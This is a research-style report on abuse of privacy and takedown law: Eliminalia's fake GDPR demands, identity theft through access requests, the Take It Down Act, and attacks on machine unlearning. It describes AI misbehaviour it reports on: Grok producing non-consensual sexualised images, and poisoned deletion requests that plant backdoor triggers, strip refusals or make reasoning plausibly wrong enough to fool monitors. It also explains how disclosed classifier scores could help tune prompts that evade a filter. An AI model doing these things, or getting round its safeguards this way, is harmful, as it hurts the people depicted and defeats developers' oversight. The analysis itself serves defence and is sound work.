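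Reputation firms work for both honest and dishonest clients. Eliminalia, founded in Barcelona in 2013, promised to erase its clients' pasts. Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit that continues the work of murdered journalists, obtained nearly 50,000 of its internal documents. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) reported that the leak named around 1,500 current and former clients in 50 countries. Some were ordinary people who wanted to remove malicious posts, but hundreds had been accused or convicted of crimes such as fraud, drug trafficking and money laundering, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's investigation *Eliminalia* (OCCRP, 2023).

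One client paid Eliminalia €110,000 to target about 300 articles. Area, an Italian surveillance company, paid at least €100,000 to target 72 reports that the United States had fined it for supplying equipment to Syria. These payments work out to roughly €370 and €1,400 an article. Area said that it had hired Eliminalia to use only legal means and that many of the reports were inaccurate. Eliminalia's lawyers declined to answer the journalists' questions.

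Many of Eliminalia's privacy demands were plainly false. An employee signed them "Raul Soto" and posed as a European Commission official. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent news sites, received one and traced it to Eliminalia. The Elephant's *Dark Web* (2021) had described the fake GDPR complaints and fake legal email addresses two years before the leak. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* documented the back-dated copies that Eliminalia used for copyright claims. Qurium's technical director said that Eliminalia wrote to journalists first, then to their hosting companies if they resisted, and tried to bury the article in search results if that failed.

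In Mexico, one article was targeted under both laws, which allows a comparison. In 2018 the news site Página 66 published an investigation into a video surveillance company with a state contract. The founder of the parent company hired Eliminalia the following year. An email then arrived from the "Compliance Department" of the European Union, alleging that the article broke the GDPR. The journalist, Daniel Sánchez, took advice from a press freedom group and left the article up. A month later the site's American host received a copyright notice that cited a back-dated copy of the article. The host ordered Sánchez to remove the article or lose the site. He appealed unsuccessfully, then complied. The man named on the notice said someone had used his name without his consent.

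The privacy demand failed because Sánchez could ignore it, whereas the host risked losing its safe harbour. Such emails can still do harm. OCCRP, which received one in 2019 about its reporting on a Swiss bank, says reputation firms send them to get articles deleted or simply to waste publishers' time. Google has also made mistakes over real delisting claims. OCCRP reported that Google briefly removed an article by the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia about a company that cleans up clients' reputations, and told the newsroom that the text violated the GDPR. The European Federation of Journalists' *Open letter to the European Commission* (2023), from press organisations in June of that year, warned of "increasing abuses" of privacy law. By then Eliminalia had renamed itself iData Protection.

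### Stealing data with an access request

Other attackers can use access requests to obtain information. In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested how easily a stranger could use one to steal personal data. Pavur played the attacker, and Knerr agreed to be the victim. He could start only with details a stranger might find or guess, namely her full name, email addresses and phone numbers. He could send emails and fake simple documents, but could not forge a passport or a signature, or break into her accounts.

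Pavur created a Gmail address in her name and sent a letter to 150 organisations in two waves of 75. He added what he had learned from the first wave to the letters in the second.

He designed the letter to pressure its reader. He asked for everything the organisation held on him, including paper files, backups and voice recordings, which would be hard to collect within the one-month limit. He also asked about data breaches, to hint at a coming lawsuit. He offered proof of identity, but only if it was "proportional" to the data and only through a secure online portal. Many smaller organisations had no such portal, so they had to build one within a month, ask for documents by insecure email, or accept weaker proof.

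About a quarter of the 150 organisations never answered. Of those that did, around two-thirds revealed whether Knerr had used their services. These included dating sites, where just having an account can be sensitive. Slightly more than half of the 150 held data about her and responded as follows.

| Response from organisations that held her data | Share |
|---|---|
| Sent sensitive data without checking identity | About 25% |
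| Asked for proof that an attacker could easily steal or forge | 15% |
| Asked for proof beyond this attacker's reach | About 40% |
| Denied holding data, although she had an account | 5% |
| Mistook the letter for an erasure request and deleted her account unchecked | 3% |

By these shares, about 20 organisations sent data to an unverified stranger, and about a dozen more would probably have done so if given a forged document. The strongest common check, and the simplest, was asking the requester to log in or to write from the email address on the account.

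Some organisations dropped their identity checks under mild pressure. A gaming company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue asked for a login, then sent the data anyway when Pavur said he had forgotten the password. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. Several organisations, one of them a cybersecurity company, accepted a bank statement with everything blacked out except a name and address.

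Pavur obtained more than 60 pieces of Knerr's personal information, counting each type of data from each provider once. He and Knerr rated about 15% of them highly sensitive. An education company sent him her US Social Security number. Different organisations disclosed parts of her credit card details, which together gave him ten digits of the card number, the expiry date, the bank and the postcode. A threat intelligence firm she had never heard of sent him her passwords from earlier breaches, and some still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at an online bank.

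The experiment had one victim, whom the attacker knew, and the researchers chose the organisations informally, mostly from Britain and the United States. It dates from the GDPR's second year, and companies may have improved since. But the attacker was weak, and someone able to forge a passport or take over an email account would probably have obtained more. The largest companies handled the request well, and the smallest mostly ignored it. Non-profits and organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for around 70% of the mishandled requests. Pavur and Knerr suggested that such organisations are large enough to fear the GDPR but too small to have invested much in complying with it.

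### An AI developer's user logs

The following points about AI developers are inferences from the law and these parallel cases. The largest developers resemble the organisations that did best, because they can require a user to log in before sending any data. Smaller companies that run companion chatbots may resemble the mid-sized organisations, and they hold conversations far more intimate than a list of train journeys. A login does not help with people who have no account but are named in other users' chats, and it does not stop an abusive partner who has the victim's phone.

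A user who has misused a model poses a different problem, because they can make a truthful request in their own name. For example, someone might use a chatbot to prepare a fraud and then ask the developer to erase the logs. Article 17 of the GDPR makes exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims, but it does not mention the safety of AI models or the prevention of misuse.

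The developer could still refuse, arguing that it needs the logs for their original purpose or that it has overriding legitimate grounds to keep them. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. If the user disputes a ban, the exception for legal claims probably applies. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a developer could not rely on it to keep a European user's logs for an incident report to California.

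The main developers already reserve the right to keep some of this material. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy guidance allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if they were flagged as breaking its usage policy, and to keep the scores from its safety classifiers (programs that rate text for signs of misuse) for up to seven years. OpenAI said it removed deleted chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for security or legal reasons. If human reviewers had seen a Gemini conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it, but disconnected it from the user's account.

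These policies protect evidence that a developer has already noticed. A careful misuser would delete everything before anyone flagged it, without needing a formal request. If investigators discovered a coordinated campaign two months later, they might find the flagged conversations but not the harmless-looking ones that showed how the accounts were connected.

Access requests could help someone who misuses a model learn how its safeguards work. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data, along with the purposes, the recipients, the source and the planned storage period. If software alone has made a decision that seriously affects them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A classifier's score for a user's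 message, or a reviewer's note about the user, is probably personal data too.

An attacker could send a model 1,000 versions of a forbidden question and then request their personal data. The model's replies would show only which versions got through. The classifier's scores, if disclosed, would show how close the blocked ones came, which would make it much easier to find wording that the classifier misses. But the scores would arrive a month or more later, and the developer might have updated the classifier by then.

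Under Article 15, the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which the GDPR's preamble says include trade secrets. A developer might therefore withhold the scores and give only the reason for a ban. But in 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about automated credit checks, that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A developer would also find it hard to dismiss the whole request as abusive, because it would have to prove that the request was "manifestly unfounded" or excessive. The Court has since examined this test in its Brillen Rottler judgment.

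The developer has a stronger case for withholding information when the flag came from another person's report. The reporter's identity is their own personal data, and revealing it to a banned user could expose them to retaliation.

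## The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The US Take It Down Act gives online platforms two days to remove an intimate image, while European law allows a month for an erasure request. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) traces the law to an October 2023 case in which classmates of two high school students used AI to turn photos from the students' social media profiles into fake explicit images. The families asked for a federal law at a hearing in June 2024, and Congress passed the Act in 2025.

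### What the Act requires

The U.S. Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. "Intimate" has a narrow legal meaning, roughly nudity or sexual acts.

A valid request needs little more than a signature and an unsworn statement of good faith, which must include any relevant information that would help the platform judge whether the person depicted consented to publication. That person does not have to prove who they are, and a representative can send the request for them without having to prove their authority.

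Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", although the law firm Orrick says in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear.

A platform risks the penalty of up to $53,088 only if it fails to "reasonably comply". That wording ought to leave room for honest mistakes and for refusing doubtful requests. The FTC's guidance for businesses also allows for refusals, since it tells platforms to let people know whether they removed the content "or if not, why". However, *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, by the law firm Reed Smith, advises that one complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows that someone made a valid request and the image is still online. A cautious company will plan for this stricter reading.

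The Act has no counter-notice procedure and no penalty for a false request, and it does not require the platform to tell the person who posted the image. Under the DMCA, by contrast, someone who knowingly lies in a takedown notice can owe damages to the person harmed by the lie. Lying in a Take It Down request might still break other laws, such as those against fraud.

People can also use truthful requests under the Act to hide matters of public interest. The Act's criminal offence of publishing an intimate image of an adult does not cover images that show a matter of public concern, or disclosures made in good faith to the police or for a legitimate scientific purpose. The section on removal has no such exceptions, so a person can make a valid request to remove an image that somebody else published lawfully.

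The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith only if the facts made it "apparent" that the image was published unlawfully. A platform that deleted a holiday photo without opening it might not qualify. This condition gives reviewers a reason to look at the image, but little reason to check who sent the request.

### Which AI products it covers

The Act covers public forums for user-generated content and services that publish or make available non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. It exempts email and broadband providers, as well as most services that mainly offer content they have selected themselves.

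Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the clearest case among AI products because it posts images in public threads on the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, before the removal duty took effect. They used an AI model and human reviewers to check about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had generated an image. Around 3% of these, or roughly 1,500, produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

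The Act would not cover all of these pictures. About 42% of the successful requests involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, while others asked for swimwear or a more revealing outfit. A fake picture of someone in a bikini may humiliate them, but it is probably not an intimate image under the Act. The duty also applies to images, not to the model that makes them. After X removes one picture, Grok could generate a different one from the same photo, and the victim would have to send another removal request.

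The FTC also treats "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photos, as covered platforms. It sent warning letters to 12 of them, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC's template for these letters (2026) quotes both parts of the definition of a covered platform without specifying which one applies.

An image or video generator with a public feed probably falls under the Act too. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises AI companies that coverage depends mainly on what users can do on the platform. In an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) write that the test seems to apply to each service separately. A developer could therefore have to accept requests about its public gallery even if its chatbot were exempt. But Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan add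 that nobody knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". OpenAI began taking reports from the public before the duty took effect. Its representative Chan Park told the US Senate that the company opened an online form for reporting illegal content when it launched its video generator, Sora.

Private chatbots are harder to classify. A developer can argue that a chatbot is not a forum, and that an image shown to one user has not been published. The FTC's letters to nudify sites weaken the second argument, because such tools usually create the image in private and leave the customer to distribute it, as Fontana and colleagues note. But those sites exist to make intimate images. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer forbids such images does not make them available as a regular part of its business, even if some users get past the safeguards. The letters are also not formal determinations,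 so they do not settle the question.

### A false request, step by step

This example is invented, but it follows the Act and the procedure on X's help page, *US Take It Down Act*. A safety researcher wants to show that an image generator produces realistic nudes despite its developer's rules. She has it generate a nude image of a woman who does not exist and posts the image on X, which permits consensual adult nudity. A man who sells access to the generator wants the post removed.

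1. The seller opens X's form, which does not require an account, and enters the link to the post.
2. He claims to be the woman in the picture. He signs with an invented name, states that he never agreed to publication, and gives a new email address.
3. X's reviewer opens the post and sees a realistic nude with a visible face. Nothing in the picture shows whether the woman exists, let alone whether she consented.
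4. The reviewer could ask for a photo of the sender's face. The Act neither requires nor forbids this, but many real victims would hesitate to send one, and waiting for an answer uses up the 48 hours. Deleting the post is the safer choice for X.
5. X deletes the image and notifies the seller. It also looks for identical copies, including those in posts by other people discussing the researcher's findings.
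6. The researcher may be able to appeal under X's own rules, but the Act gives her no right to an explanation or a reply.

If X refused, the seller could complain to the FTC through its public website. The complaint would look much like a real victim's, and X would have to explain why it judged the request invalid.

An attacker could also send false requests in bulk to overwhelm the reviewers. If 10,000 arrived at once and each took five minutes to check, the platform would have about 833 hours of work. Finishing within 48 hours would take about 52 people working eight hours a day. Real victims' requests would wait in the same queue, and the platform could clear it fastest by deleting everything reported.

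### How one wrong decision could spread

Platforms find copies of an image using a hash, a short code that software computes from the image. Identical files produce the same hash, so a platform can recognise a copy without keeping the image. Perceptual hashing can also detect altered copies, and Orrick suggests that platforms consider it.

The FTC advises companies to consider sharing fingerprints with each other, though the Act does not require it. Fingerprints of images showing adults go to StopNCII.org, and those of images showing minors go to a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Other platforms can then block the same images.

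If X shared the fingerprint of the researcher's picture, other platforms could block the picture without receiving a request. They would see that it matched an entry on a list of abusive images, but not the unproven claim that put it there. Their reviewers could inspect the picture, but would learn no more about consent from it than X's reviewer did. Even if the researcher persuaded X to restore her post, the other platforms would keep blocking the picture until someone withdrew the fingerprint and they updated their lists.

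This chain of events is an inference from how sharing works, not a recorded case. It would also be a limited means of censorship. A fingerprint blocks one picture and perhaps its close variants, but the researcher could still describe her findings in words. She could also post an edited version of the picture. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that edits often defeat the matching. Abusers can exploit the same weakness to upload an image again after a genuine removal.

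### Speed and its price

Li and colleagues also provide the best evidence that victims needed a law with a deadline. They used AI to create realistic nude images of five fictional people and posted 50 of them on X from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported as copyright infringement within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images reported under its nudity policy during the three-week study, and the accounts that had posted them faced no consequences.

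Copyright was a poor substitute for a privacy law. The person who takes a photo usually owns the copyright, so a victim often has no copyright claim to a picture that someone else took. A copyright notice also requires victims to give their full name and address. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Qiwei Li, who led the study, said legal pressure works but platform goodwill does not.

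The study also suggests that X did little to check who was filing copyright claims. According to Hindi, the researchers posed as the people in the pictures, who did not exist, so X acted on 25 claims from fictional people. The study was small, covered only one platform, and was not designed to test identity checks. Still, it shows that the lack of checking that speeds up removal for victims can also speed it up for impostors.

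X has since added a dedicated Take It Down form and promises to remove images within 48 hours if they break its rules. If it ignored 25 valid requests today, it could owe up to $1.3 million. Other platforms have also added or adapted forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a May 2026 check of 16 apps and platforms that found some way to report fake intimate images on all except Apple's App Store. But having a form does not prove that a platform acts on reports, and the 2024 results cannot show how X handles them now.

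The deadline also means that survivors no longer depend on a platform's goodwill. Reporting an image starts the 48-hour clock, and survivors can go to the FTC if the platform does nothing, according to *One year after the Take It Down Act* by RAINN, a US organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence. Survivors still have to find the images themselves and report them again when they reappear on another site.

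Critics accept that the harm is serious but object to how the law deals with it. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", and the digital rights group EFF argues that it gives powerful people a new way to remove lawful speech they dislike. *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, The Verge, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the Act might do little for victims and could make censorship easier. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the Act gives platforms an incentive to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false requests against trans people, sex workers and political speech. President Trump added to the concern about political speech when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

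False takedown requests seem to threaten political speech less than lawful nudity. Most political posts contain no intimate image, so a reviewer who opens one can reject the request immediately. An adult performer's own video meets the definition of an intimate image, and only the claim that it was posted without consent is false, so a stalker or competitor who impersonates the performer is much harder to catch. False requests against researchers who publish explicit AI output as evidence of a safety failure are also hard to catch, though few researchers have reason to publish it.

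The worst sites may also ignore the law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes a deepfake forum that, as far as the researchers could tell, honours neither copyright notices nor Take It Down requests. False requests work best against platforms that try to comply, and some real victims will get no help from the sites where their images circulate.

### Enforcement since May 2026

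Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 companies of their duties (FTC, 2026). They included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. On 20 May, the FTC sent warning letters to nudify sites. It alleged potential violations, including the lack of any removal process, and told each site to contact the agency within 48 hours.

No penalty case against a platform appears to have followed. The FTC was still collecting complaints in September, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals under the Act's criminal provisions. By the time the removal duty took effect, they had won a conviction and recently announced two arrests, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

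Neither the FTC nor the major platforms appear to have published figures on false requests. The Act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, and no public archive collects the requests as Lumen does for copyright notices. Publishing the requests in full would expose victims, but without even anonymous totals, outsiders cannot tell how common abuse is.

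## Deletion requests aimed at trained models

A platform can remove an intimate image by deleting it from its servers. A developer that has trained a model on the image has a harder task, because deleting the training file prevents the developer from using it again but does not change the trained model.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

For each of an enormous number of examples, a training program measures the error in the model's prediction and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Each example affects many weights that other examples also affect, so no part of the model holds only one person's data. Deleting the training files does not change the model's answers, because the model does not read those files when it answers a question.

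A developer who receives an erasure request about a model can respond in three ways:

- **Block outputs.** The developer leaves the weights alone and adds a filter that stops certain answers, such as any that contain a particular name. This is quick and cheap, but the data still influences the model.
- **Retrain.** The developer trains a new model without the data. This removes the data's influence completely, but costs a great deal. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 34 days on 1,024 specialised chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $1.7 million, and the largest models now need far more computing.
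- **Apply machine unlearning.** The developer changes the existing weights, or retrains only part of the system.

Regulators can also demand that developers delete entire models. In 2021, the FTC made the company behind the photo storage app Ever delete its users' data and the models it had trained on that data.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides unlearning methods into exact and approximate ones. Both aim for the model the developer would have got by training only on the remaining data. Exact methods produce this model by retraining, but reduce how much retraining is needed. Approximate methods adjust the existing model's weights and only come close to it.

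The best-known exact method splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a small model on each. The small models vote on every answer. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak tested this in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), using three shards on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The sharded system classified 94.6% of test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a single model. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted up to 30% of the data, whereas a single model retrained from scratch lost almost no accuracy.

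Sharding also saves less work when many requests arrive. With 20 shards, one request means retraining 5% of the system, while 60 requests spread at random mean retraining about 95% of it on average. An attacker could run up a developer's costs with many small requests. The developer could limit the damage by collecting requests and retraining once a month, since the GDPR allows at least that long. But a frontier language model is normally one large network rather than several small ones whose outputs are combined by vote, so sharding would require a different design from the start.

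Approximate unlearning is cheaper. Its most basic form, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, write one step of it as:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L_F(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights before the step, and θ′ for the weights after it.
- F is the forget set.
- L_F(θ) is the loss, a measure of the model's average error on the forget set.
- ∇L_F(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest.
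- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Ordinary training has a minus sign where this formula has a plus. For text, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each word of the correct answer. For a one-word answer, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the word a probability of 90%, 2.3 at 10%, and 6.9 at 0.1%. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

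The same step also affects everything else the model has learned. Kim and colleagues estimate the change in loss on some other dataset D as:

ΔL(D) ≈ η ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

Here g_F and g_D are the gradients for the forget set and for D, and the angle brackets denote their inner product, which measures how far they point in the same direction. Forgetting F also makes the model worse at D if the gradients point in largely the same direction, but hardly affects D if the inner product is close to zero. Many methods therefore add a second term that keeps the loss low on a retain set, a sample of data the model should still handle well.

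### Attacks through the forget set

Gradient ascent updates the model on whatever the forget set contains, even data the model never trained on. A developer that accepts a forget set prepared by the requester in effect lets a stranger write training data for its model. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that such files are hard to audit. They might include other people's data or hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the model's behavior when it appears in a prompt.

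Hu and colleagues studied this risk in 2023. In their scenario, a cloud company runs a model for its developer but does not hold the training data, so it relies on users to submit the samples they want removed. The attacker can only query the model, but can alter the samples before submitting them. This makes the model lose more than removing the originals would justify, such as its ability to do a different task. Hu and colleagues called this "over-unlearning" and found that it reduced performance across several types of model.

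Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, measured how much malicious deletion requests could reduce a model's accuracy. They attacked two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each request contained 10 to 100 images that looked almost identical to real training images. An attacker with full access to the CIFAR-10 model could reduce its accuracy on new images to 3.6%, worse than random guessing among ten classes. The reported drops imply that the model scored about 88% after an honest request. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.4%.

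Attackers with less access did less damage. The table gives the accuracy drops Huang and colleagues reported on the CIFAR-10 training images that nobody had asked to delete.

| What the attacker had | Drop with 10 images | Drop with 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | 93.7 points | 95.5 points |
| Real training images, and a way to measure the effect of trial requests | 42.1 points | 15.3 points |
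| Random pixels, and a way to measure the effect of trial requests | 67.1 points | 20.9 points |
| Full access to a similar model that the attacker had trained | 68.0 points | 3.9 points |

The paper's summary also gives an accuracy of 8.5% on new CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could only measure the effect of trial requests, but its detailed results show a much smaller drop, of at most 38 points. Even this attacker is unrealistically strong, because someone who sends a legal demand and waits a month for the outcome cannot test hundreds of versions first. The attacker with a similar model is more realistic, and did serious damage only with small requests.

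Huang and colleagues could also target a single class of image, ruining the model's accuracy on it while every other class lost less than ten percentage points. Another attack used genuine, unaltered training images, so checking that the data was in the training set would not stop it. Deleting a typical set of ten such images gave an error rate of 3.8% on the remaining training data, but deleting a carefully chosen ten raised it to 30.9%.

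### Language and reasoning models

More recent experiments have attacked language models. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that a manipulated deletion request could link forgetting to common, harmless words, so that when other users included those words in ordinary prompts, the model responded as if they had asked about the deleted material. According to Promptfoo's *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation* (2025), the models were small versions of Llama and Mistral, with seven to eight billion weights. Ren and colleagues also proposed a defence that trains the model to forget only the intended subject.

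A poisoned forget set can also make the forgetting reversible. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a model that appeared in standard checks to have lost the targeted knowledge, but recovered it when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. This is a particular safety concern because researchers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer could release a model, believing the knowledge was gone, while the attacker could still retrieve it.

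In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In one test, the model had to classify short texts as positive or negative. They selected 20 texts that it had classified correctly, then looked for deletions that would make it misclassify them and justify its wrong answers convincingly. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was wrong and another AI model judged the reasoning coherent. When a request covered 5% of the training data and contained altered text, it succeeded about three times as often as a random request of the same size.

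In another test, as the share of deleted data rose from 2% to 10%, the model's reasoning score fell by 40% to 70%, while its final answers stayed at least as good as before. The score measured how much of the reference reasoning's wording the model reproduced, so it would also have fallen if the model had reasoned soundly in different words.

The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data. Chen and colleagues also prepared attacks on one model with data from Twitter, then used them against other models trained on different data. Some of these reached 85% to 94% of the highest success rate in the comparison. We can't tell from these relative figures how often the attacks succeeded.

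Developers check models' reasoning for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. This monitoring would become less reliable if a deletion left a model giving wrong answers with plausible reasons. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not test a monitoring system.

They also attacked ordinary language models. Mistral 7B lost nearly all of its ability to produce the right text about the targeted data. But deleting the same amount of data at random, without an attacker, reduced its score by about 38%.

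### Honest requests can do damage too

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when a forget set does not match the information stored in the model. People who ask for erasure usually cannot see what a model has memorised about them, so they may leave out some memorised facts and include others that the model never learned.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B and fictitious authors so that the researchers could control which facts the model was trained on. The model had learned ten facts about each of 20 authors. One deletion request covered five of the ten facts about each author, and a broader request added five more per author that the model had not been trained on. The table shows the average probability the model gave to correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

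| Type of fact | Before | After a request for known facts only | After a request that added unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts missing from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Facts about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

Adding the unknown facts barely improved the forgetting but did much more harm to the rest of the model. The second formula above explains why. The gradient for a memorised fact is aimed largely at that fact, but when the model has never learned a fact, there is nothing specific to erase, so the gradient overlaps with the model's general ability to answer questions.

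The request that covered only known facts had a different problem. The probability of the facts it left out fell only as much as that of facts about unrelated authors, so the model had not specifically forgotten them. A person who left something out of a request would still have that information exposed.

Unlearning also damaged the model's other knowledge when the forget set exactly matched what the model had learned. In a larger test, Kim and colleagues applied gradient ascent to exactly the information that the model had learned about 10% of the authors. The probability of correct answers about other authors fell from 0.99 to 0.33. When the procedure also trained on a retain set, the probability fell only to 0.84. Part of the damage in the attack experiments may therefore come from crude unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent alone, that few careful developers would use.

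Standard tests may miss this damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that models could lose harmless knowledge while their scores on common benchmarks stayed almost the same. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that one popular unlearning method made models misbehave when an ordinary question contained words from the forget set. This resembles the effect of the attack by Ren and colleagues but can happen without an attacker, so a developer that noticed the problem might not be able to tell whether the requester had intended it.

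One remedy is to stop accepting forget sets from requesters. Kim and colleagues prompted the model for information about a person and built the forget set from its answers. *From Anchors to Supervision* similarly requires only a name or a short description from the requester. An attacker can then no longer tamper with the training text, but can suppress information more easily, because a single name covers everything the model can produce about the person. Removing a famous person can also reduce the model's performance on other topics. In one of that paper's tests, the model's score on general trivia questions fell from 0.41 to 0.17.

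### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning may also fail to remove the data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that existing methods suppressed sensitive answers but left the underlying knowledge in the model's internal activity. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) showed that an unlearned model can reveal which questions its developer made it forget, because it reacts to them differently from other questions. An outsider could use this to find out what somebody wanted to hide. The attack works best when the forgotten names and topics also appear in other data.

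*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable for unlearning procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set, as in the cloud service that Hu and colleagues described. For example, a very simple model might learn one number, the lowest positive example in its data. A dataset with positive examples at 3, 4 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 would both produce a model with the number 3. If someone asks to delete the example at 3, retraining would give 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning procedure receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it cannot give the right result for both.

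Radić and colleagues extended this argument to several standard learning methods, including support vector machines. For these, they showed that no useful procedure of this kind can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of retraining, even when it deletes a single example. The developer could avoid this limit by storing more information about the training data in the model, but that would partly defeat the purpose of erasure. It could instead keep the remaining training data, which it would also need for checking requests.

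*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient unlearning methods for large neural networks cannot reliably match retraining because their results depend on the model's training history. Two models trained on the same data could therefore react differently to the same deletion, so a developer could not assume that a request harmless to one version would be harmless to the next.

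### Could a deletion weaken refusals?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and unlearning can undo that training. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) deliberately undid it in two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, to which they had full access. They collected harmful prompts in one area along with each model's own refusals, then used the refusals as the forget set.

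Removing refusals about general safety reduced Mistral's refusal rate in that area from 94% to 37%. The rate also fell in areas the researchers had not targeted, from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity and from 97% to 40% for bias. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 98% to 18% for safety and from 93% to 13% for cybersecurity. Both models scored almost the same as before on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the change.

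The spillover depended on the subject. Removing refusals about cybersecurity reduced Mistral's safety refusals from 94% to 64%, but Qwen's only from 98% to 91%. Mushtaq and colleagues repaired some of the damage by including refusals from the other areas in a retain set. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to their original level, but its refusals about bias recovered only to 57%.

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) found that further training on harmless examples could also weaken refusals, including in some smaller commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Safety scores fell by about 50 points on average. The attackers in that study trained the models themselves rather than sending deletion requests.

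No published case shows an erasure request weakening a deployed model's refusals, and most such requests would cover data that has no bearing on when a model refuses, such as an address or medical history. The risk is greater when the data is a user's own conversations. Someone who has repeatedly tried to misuse a chatbot will have a history with many refusals. If the developer had trained on those conversations and then unlearned them by gradient ascent, the forget set would resemble the one that Mushtaq and colleagues used. This is an inference, and it depends on several choices by the developer. The developer could prevent most of the harm by leaving its own model's replies out of the forget set, or by testing refusals in every area before releasing the new version.

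### From the laboratory to a real developer

The biggest difference between these experiments and an attack on a large commercial model is that the law does not require a developer to accept a forget set from the requester. Article 17 of the GDPR does not entitle the requester to supply a training file or choose the method. A developer that receives a deletion request can search its own data for the person's details and build the forget set itself. The attacker can then influence the forget set only indirectly, mostly through data they placed in the training set earlier.

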